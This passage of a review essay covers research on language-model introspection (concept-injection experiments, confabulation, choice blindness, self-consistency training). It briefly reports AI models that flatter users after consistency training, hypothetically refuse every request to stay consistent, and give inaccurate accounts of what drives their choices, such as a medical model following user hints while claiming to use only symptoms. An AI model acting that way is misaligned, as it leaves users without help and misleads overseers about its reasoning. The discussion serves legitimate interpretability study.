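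Lindsey tested for this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post on 14 downloadable models, objects that counting answers can hide a push of the same size. It measures how far a model leans towards "yes":

Lean = log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and the lean towards "yes", measured in log-odds, is −3 for the question about injected thoughts and −10 for "Is the Earth flat?" An injection that adds 4 to both raises the chance of "yes" from 5% to 73% on the first question, but only from about 0.005% to 0.25% on the second. Someone who counted answers would think the injection had affected only the first question.

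On average, injection pushed the 14 models no further towards "yes" on the question about thoughts than on the factual questions, though individual models differed greatly in both directions. It also tended to push firm "yes" answers, such as to "Is the Earth round?", towards "no", so it seems to weaken firm answers of either kind. When the question named a concept, the models leaned towards "yes" about equally whether the researcher had injected that concept or an unrelated one.

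These results are good evidence that a "yes" from such models means little on its own. They are weaker evidence that the models notice nothing, because a model that noticed a disturbance without recognising the concept would also fail the last test.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried more elaborate control questions on two of the largest downloadable models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in *another* model as in itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, a strong injection led it to claim in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at such layers it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these absurd claims, so a push towards "yes" explains part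 of the effect but probably not all of it.

### Noticing that something happened

Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that the models often named the wrong concept after reporting an injection. They injected 821 concepts, and at Qwen's best layer for detection, it reported an injection in 53.9% of usable answers. Its rate of naming the right concept never exceeded 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, but it made up only 21.3% of Llama's wrong guesses.

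When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. If they could partly read the injected concept, one would expect their mistakes to be related to it, such as "rock" for "granite". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it is. When the models do name the right concept, it is because the injection has made them more likely to talk about it.

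Two further experiments support this separation. In one, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the injected word, so that the word was visible in the conversation. This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, and correct naming fell sharply.

Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices. A model may detect that something is unusual and then make up the details, much as a person knows that she prefers one pair of stockings and makes up the reason.

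### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

A model may detect that something is unusual without detecting a change to its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with injections were unusual, so either kind of detection would produce the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they changed only the text. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

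Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they frequently reported an injected thought when the researchers had only changed the prompt. When the researchers asked them whether the prompt, the activations or nothing had been changed, neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama tended to report changed activations, and Qwen tended to report no change.

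Singh and colleagues are right that success in the original test doesn't show that a model can recognise interference with its activations as such. But their own test is hard to interpret. The instruction to be obsessed appeared in the text just before the question, so a model could have identified it by reading, without introspection. A model that fails to identify it may not have understood the three options, in which case its answers are weak evidence of what it can detect internally.

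They also re-examined a different kind of test, in which a model has to predict labels that researchers calculate from its activations. Ji-An and colleagues had given Llama-3.1-8B descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby that one loved or hated her, and sorted the descriptions into two groups by the activations they produced. After seeing labelled examples, the model could often tell which group a new description belonged to. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the model monitored its activations.

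But the groups partly followed the meaning of the text, such as whether the action was wrong. When Singh and colleagues built labels that no longer matched any such meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier did at least as well as the model, although it was given only the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them.

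Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had used labels for how strongly a model held on to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. In that case, a classifier needed only the two names involved:

| Share of labels predicted correctly | Llama 3-70B, strength of the known fact | Llama 3-70B, strength of the false claim | Gemma 3-27B, strength of the known fact | Gemma 3-27B, strength of the false claim |
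|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, from examples | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees only "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The observer control applies here too, because a label can come from inside a model and still be something an outsider could work out from the text. The failure on meaningless labels is weaker evidence, since a model might have access to its activations but be unable to learn an arbitrary pattern in them from a few dozen examples.

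### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a first exchange whose wording they had fixed. They then switched the injection off, asked the model about it, and read the probability of "yes" directly from the network. A model stores intermediate results for each word it reads and uses them later, so traces of the injection could remain. Because the wording was fixed, the model couldn't have learned of the injection from strange words in its own output, and no injection was pushing it towards an answer when it was asked.

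With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model's earlier internal states can affect its later ones and summarized Lindsey's results. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If the document had simply encouraged the model to say "yes", the probability without an injection should have risen by much more than 0.6 points.

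Injection hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than the answer to the question about injection, so uncertainty may still explain some of the effect.

The prompt's wording affected accuracy in ways that are hard to explain if the model was simply introspecting. The model did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had fine-tuned it as when they told it the truth. It was most accurate, at 84% (the average of its accuracy with and without an injection), when the prompt paired meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. With Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

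Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. Under the best prompt, readings of its internal state before the last layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". That is far more specific than a guess of "apple". But Lederman and Mahowald point out that such readings may show only that the injected concept is still present in the network, not that the model has recognised it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and don't claim that the model monitors its own states.

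They also examined which answer the network favoured at each layer. After an injection, it strongly favoured "yes" near the end of the network, but less strongly in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. If a model can carry a signal that its final answer leaves out, a denial is poor evidence that the model detected nothing.

### Tracing the report

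*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how an injected signal reaches the answer in Google's Gemma3-27B. Features the paper calls gates push the model to say "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. A very large number of other features each respond to some kinds of injection, more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Together they suppress the gates, which lets the model say "yes". When the researchers set the main gates back to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

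Another experiment tested whether detected concepts simply point in a single direction that makes the network answer "yes". If they did, injecting the difference between two concepts might trigger a "yes", but then injecting the opposite pattern would not. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both patterns triggered a "yes", which a single direction can't explain.

Models learn to tell injected trials from ordinary ones during training that follows the initial text-prediction stage. Before this later training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. Another model gained the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, it detected far more injections, though it also gave somewhat more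 false alarms.

| Model and condition | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | about 20%, counting only answers that named the concept | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same with an informative document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
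| Gemma3-27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same without its refusal pattern | 63.8% | 7.3% |

These rates aren't a ranking of the models, because the studies used different injections and scoring rules.

Macar and colleagues found features that respond to the strength of an injection, but a model may not be able to report that strength. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) asked models to say whether anything had changed in their internal state, choose a category for the change, and rate its intensity from 0 to 10. The models didn't report the pain states the researchers had injected. Given what happened to Gemma without its refusal pattern, the models might have failed to notice these states or learned to deny having them.

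In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a harder one in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and asked the model which word it was. A general push towards answering "yes" wouldn't help a model pick the right word. Three fairly small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families named the right word on 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials on average, against 10% for guessing. Injecting random patterns of the same size didn't have this effect.

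The rates are higher than they would be across all concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 that each model located best. Llama was also prone to false alarms. With one set of labels, it correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection. The result is still the best answer to the objection about "yes".

Zou and colleagues traced these reports to two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. The first group affects whether the model reports a change, and the second affects which word it names. To separate these roles, they took the first group's output from a trial with an injection at one word and the second group's output from a trial with an injection at a different word. The models named the word from the second group's trial in about 38% to 40% of cases and the word from the first group's trial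 in 3% to 5%.

In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, Shiller repeats a year of these experiments on a wide range of models. He finds the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection and generally undermine the case for it. Only developers can examine the most promising models, so he thinks it is now up to them to show that their models are different.

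That seems a fair place to put the burden of proof, though it leaves part of the question open. Zou's localisation results and Macar's gates are hard to explain unless some information about the disturbance reaches the report. It is still disputed whether a model that uses this information is introspecting.

### Would an alarm be enough?

Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be accurate, and they would depend on the internal state directly, not through any earlier output. But the rule would not understand that state. It would also answer Lindsey's yes-or-no question correctly, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that a model meets his fourth criterion.

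They therefore require a second-order representation, as inner-sense theories do. They compare a system without one to a program that only uses the values in its memory, and a system with one to a program that can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. They want evidence about how the network produces its reports, because an alarm and a true monitor can give the same answers. Even passing their three-way test would not satisfy them, because the model might have a separate alarm for each kind of interference.

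There is a good case for demanding such evidence. The circuit that Macar and colleagues describe could be an elaborate alarm, in which many detectors together switch off a default "no". Researchers can also examine a model's computations in full, so the demand is reasonable for models, even if it might not be for people.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model's output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Lederman and Mahowald likewise argue that noticing an anomaly without knowing its content fits leading theories of human introspection. If a person notices that her mood has dropped but knows nothing else about it, we would ordinarily say that she has introspected, and she too may be relying on a fairly simple signal.

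Singh and colleagues' demand is reasonable as a test of the strong claim that models inspect their own states, but it is too strict as a test of whether a report carries information. A smoke alarm carries information if it goes off when there is smoke and stays quiet when there isn't, even if it doesn't represent smoke.

The two sides might agree on a test of flexibility. An alarm is built for one response, but a model that represented its state should be able to use the same information in several ways. For instance, it should be able to report which concept had changed, where and how strongly, and take the change into account in a later decision. Zou's models could report where the change was, but the evidence that models can identify the concept is mixed.

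### From an odd thought to a reason

Even a perfect detector of injected concepts might be useless for explaining a choice. Unlike most reasons for a choice, an injected concept stands out because it doesn't fit the context. A mechanism that detected only anomalies would miss the renter's liking for the kitchen, which wasn't unusual. It would also miss many influences that people and models fail to mention, such as the position of the stockings or a professor's opinion in a prompt.

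An explanation also has to connect a state to an act. In the main experiment, the model only has to detect that "bread" is present, not report whether "bread" changed anything it did. Studies that compare a model's reported decision weights with the parts of the network that produce its choices come closer to testing that connection.

In one experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the word, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. So Claude's account of what it had done depended on its earlier internal state as well as on whether the word suited the conversation.

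This resembles choice blindness, but people who received the wrong photograph often defended it, whereas Claude normally disowned a word it hadn't chosen. It apparently did so by checking the word against what it had been representing beforehand, the kind of check those people failed to make. The check can still go wrong. Claude hadn't written "bread" with or without the injection, so after the injection it was right that the concept had been active but wrong that this was why the word was there.

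In a closer test of self-explanation, researchers would inject a concept, such as "kitchen", while a model makes a choice, then ask the model why it chose as it did. They would need to compare cases where the injection changed the choice with cases where an equally strong injection did not. A model that only detected the concept in its activations would give it as the reason in both kinds of case.

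## Can giving a reason make it true?

An explanation can affect what an agent does next. After the renter tells her friend that she chose her flat for its kitchen, she may start cooking more, show the kitchen to visitors and, a year later, turn down a flat with a poor kitchen. If she actually chose the flat to be near her sister, her explanation was false, but she then behaved as if it were true.

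### Living up to an explanation

In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer argues that people have authority about their own minds because they can shape them. She calls this "maker's knowledge", in contrast to the knowledge of an accurate observer. Someone who says she cares about kitchens tells others what to expect of her, and they will hold her to it. If her actions don't match what she said, she keeps her authority by changing her behaviour or revising her claim.

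In *Mind-making practices* (2015), McGeer calls this the *regulative view* and compares it to learning chess. A learner has to shape her thinking to the rules, which also helps her understand what other players are doing. If her opponent makes a nonsensical move, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake and should correct it. She doesn't try to work out which private rules he is following. Likewise, McGeer thinks a person whose words and deeds don't fit together should adjust her thoughts and conduct rather than try to observe herself more accurately.

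Moran also gives people authority over what they decide, but Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) argue in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* that deciding is often not enough. They imagine a parent who always concludes, on reflection, that time with the children matters more than a promotion, yet keeps working late. Eventually the parent's spouse stops listening to these conclusions and wants the parent to find out what causes the late nights and do something about it. Moran thinks that people who manage themselves this way treat their own minds as something external, while Strijbos and de Bruin see it as a normal way to earn the right to be believed.

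They apply the idea to a shopper who chooses stockings because of their position but gives the knitting pattern as her reason. From then on she buys only that pattern and recommends it to friends, so in their view "she has made it true ever since".

But the shopper has made two claims. The first, "I like this pattern", may have become true in the shop or soon afterwards. The second, "I chose this pair for its pattern", is about a choice that the pair's position determined, and no later purchase can change that. In a footnote, Strijbos and de Bruin suggest that even the second claim might count as true, which contradicts their own story. In a later article, *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (2019), they accept that what someone does afterwards can't make a false claim about the past true. The shopper can still earn authority about her taste by acting on it, or she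 can accept the experimenters' explanation and say next time that position probably influenced her.

### Preferences that follow the explanation

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people choose differently after defending a choice they didn't make. Forty people did the original face-choosing task and explained six choices, three of which the experimenter had secretly swapped. They then chose from all the pairs again, without any swaps.

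| Pairs that people had explained | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% |
| All swaps | 56.6% |
| Swaps that people noticed | 82.5% |
| Swaps that people missed | 43.8% |

After failing to notice a swap, people went on to choose the originally rejected face 56.2% of the time. Their explanations were false, but a researcher who checked them only against this next choice would have found that they predicted it correctly more often than not. When people later rated the faces one at a time, they also rated rejected faces higher if they had received them through a swap (5.2 out of 10, compared with 4.6).

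People who missed a swap may have had weaker preferences to begin with, which could explain part of the difference between the last two rows. That difference in preferences can't explain the gap between the first two rows, because the second row includes every swap and the researchers assigned the swaps at random.

Extra time spent looking at the rejected face doesn't fully explain why people came to like it more. In a second experiment, the researchers openly gave 20 people the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. These people repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for swapped pairs in another group of 20.

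Johansson and colleagues favour Bem's self-perception theory, on which people who believe they chose a face infer from this that they like it. If so, the participants weren't trying to live up to their words. The experiment supports the claim that a false account can become true, but not McGeer's explanation of how that happens. It also can't show whether giving reasons had any effect beyond that of believing one had made the choice.

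Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these two influences in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They had 140 people mark on a tablet how much they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to put the Swedish state in charge of schools. The tablet then secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read their answers back to the experimenter, while the other half also explained them.

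Participants corrected 48.4% of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

| Answers that had crossed to the other side of the scale | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

When people accepted an altered answer, their opinion shifted further if they had also explained it. The extra shift was 9.6 points on a 100-point scale a few minutes later. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that arguing for the false answer strengthened the change, and they report the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

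This comparison may be biased by which alterations people corrected. In the first experiment, people who had to explain their answers corrected 53.3% of the alterations, compared with 43.6% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but if it isn't, the answers the explainers left uncorrected may have been the ones they cared least about. When the researchers compared all the altered answers, explaining made no significant difference. So there is good evidence that accepting a false answer changes later answers, and weaker evidence that giving reasons for it adds to the change.

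The effect may not always last. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment with faces in which preferences shifted at first, but the shift was gone a week later. Their own participants only filled in questionnaires, so we don't know whether any of them voted differently.

### When nobody has been deceived

Asking people for reasons can also change their preferences. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't.

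In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a comparison group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. For example, a student who finds it easy to describe a jam's texture may start judging jams by texture, even if she had cared mostly about taste. Evaluating every attribute may instead make the options seem more alike.

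A student can disagree with experts and still be right about her own taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons may even be better informed, though they warn that the change in attitude can have bad consequences. Either way, a researcher who asks why someone likes a jam may change the preference she is trying to explain.

### Is a false reason better than none?

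The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argued in 2018 that confabulation can help people gain knowledge or understanding. She accepts that confabulated explanations are poorly grounded and can lead to further mistakes. But if someone can't discover the real cause of her choice, her only alternative is to say "I don't know". By offering a reason, she tells others something about her preferences and gives them something to question, and their questions may help her reconsider. According to de Bruin and Strijbos, Bortolotti also mentions that such explanations can give people a more coherent picture of themselves and a stronger sense of agency.

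Bortolotti also distinguishes two shoppers who say they chose the rightmost stockings because they were the brightest. One chose them because she thought they were brightest, perhaps because their position made them look that way. She reports her reason correctly, even though she is wrong about the stockings. The other chose them because of their position and decided only afterwards that they were brightest, so he is confabulating. De Bruin and Strijbos object that we can't tell the two apart by asking, because both would give the same answer.

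A false reason can stop people looking for the real one, which is a stronger objection to the supposed benefits. If the second shopper had admitted that he didn't know why he chose the stockings, he might then have noticed that he often picks the last item he looks at. Jefferson points out that people who confabulate lack knowledge of both their past and themselves.

People may also resist the real explanation. De Bruin and Strijbos describe a choice-blindness study in which some participants doubted the researchers who told them the pictures had been swapped. De Bruin and Strijbos expect that a video would change these participants' minds, but people rarely have a video of their own decisions. The benefits Bortolotti describes also depend partly on someone questioning the false reason, and people are less likely to question a more plausible one.

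### Did the account describe the agent or change it?

If an account matches what an agent does later, the agent may have described itself accurately, or it may have changed its behaviour to fit the account. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking the account against choices the agent made before anyone asked for an explanation. If the renter's account predicts the flats she will refuse next year but not the ones she refused last year, she is probably changing her choices to fit her explanation, or her tastes have changed for some other reason.

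Cash and Oppenheimer's study offers some evidence that people weren't changing their choices to fit the reasons they gave. The weights people reported matched choices they had already made, so commitment to the reports can't explain that match. The reports also predicted choices a day or two later slightly less well than weights estimated from the earlier choices did. If people had been choosing to fit their reports, we would expect the reports to have predicted better.

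Another method is to test how an agent acts without access to its explanation. Researchers can test a language model's choices in a new conversation that leaves the explanation out. With people, they can ask only half of a group for reasons and see whether that half's choices change more.

Suppose a model says that it recommends flats mainly for their kitchens:

| Choices that the explanation predicts correctly (invented numbers) | Made before the explanation | Made later in the same conversation | Made in a new conversation |
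|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation described an existing preference | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The model changed its choices to fit the explanation | 55% | 80% | 55% |

In both cases, the explanation predicts 80% of later choices in the conversation where the model gave it. Only the other two columns show whether the preference existed before the explanation.

These methods rule out commitment, but researchers still need an observer control to establish introspection. If someone only wants to know which flats to show the renter next, it may not matter whether she described an existing preference or created one by talking about it.

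### Training words and behaviour to agree

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training language models for "self-consistency", so that related answers fit together. They include agreement between what a model says about itself and what it does. Developers can train the model's descriptions to fit its behaviour, or train its behaviour to fit its descriptions. One way to do either is to add a consistency term to the usual training score:

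Training score = usual score + λ × consistency

Consistency could be 0 when the description and behaviour agree and −1 when they don't. The number λ sets how much agreement counts. If λ is 2, each disagreement subtracts two points.

Li's *Introspective Interpretability* gives the example of a medical model that adjusts its diagnoses to fit what users suggest. Developers could train it to admit this. Or they could train it to say that it considers only relevant symptoms, in the hope that it would then stop following users' suggestions. Li recommends training explanations to match behaviour and behaviour to match explanations, because having to fit a short description might make the model's behaviour more predictable.

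Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Li points out that developers may then have to replace the original training examples, since they no longer describe the model. The experiments in *Introspective Coupling* suggest that the model's descriptions can sometimes stay accurate despite these changes.

Pres and colleagues note that a model could also avoid contradicting itself by becoming excessively cautious. A model that said it would refuse every request, and then did, would describe itself accurately but be unhelpful. They therefore recommend continuing to reward helpful answers, or limiting how far the training can change the model. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

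Even a helpful and consistent model may not be describing the mechanism behind its answers. In one proposal, a model that predicts the positions of planets also states a rule for them. The rule counts as consistent if it gives the same predictions as the model. But the network might arrive at those predictions in a completely different way, just as Claude got the right sum without carrying the one.

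Training behaviour to fit the description doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the medical model learns to ignore users' suggestions and says it relies only on symptoms. If none of the consistency checks changed the hospital's name, the model could pass them all while the name still influenced its diagnoses.

Some proposed tests would be harder to pass without describing the mechanism. Pres and colleagues suggest changing a model's activations, for example by replacing those for "Paris" with those for "Rome", and scoring whether its explanation correctly predicts the effect on its answer. Li also requires a model to explain itself more accurately than another model could with the same resources.

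A developer who trains behaviour to fit descriptions should also keep a copy of the earlier model. If a patient asks why a medical model misdiagnosed her in March, a version trained in April may accurately describe how it makes diagnoses now, but investigators would have to test that explanation on the March version to find out what went wrong.
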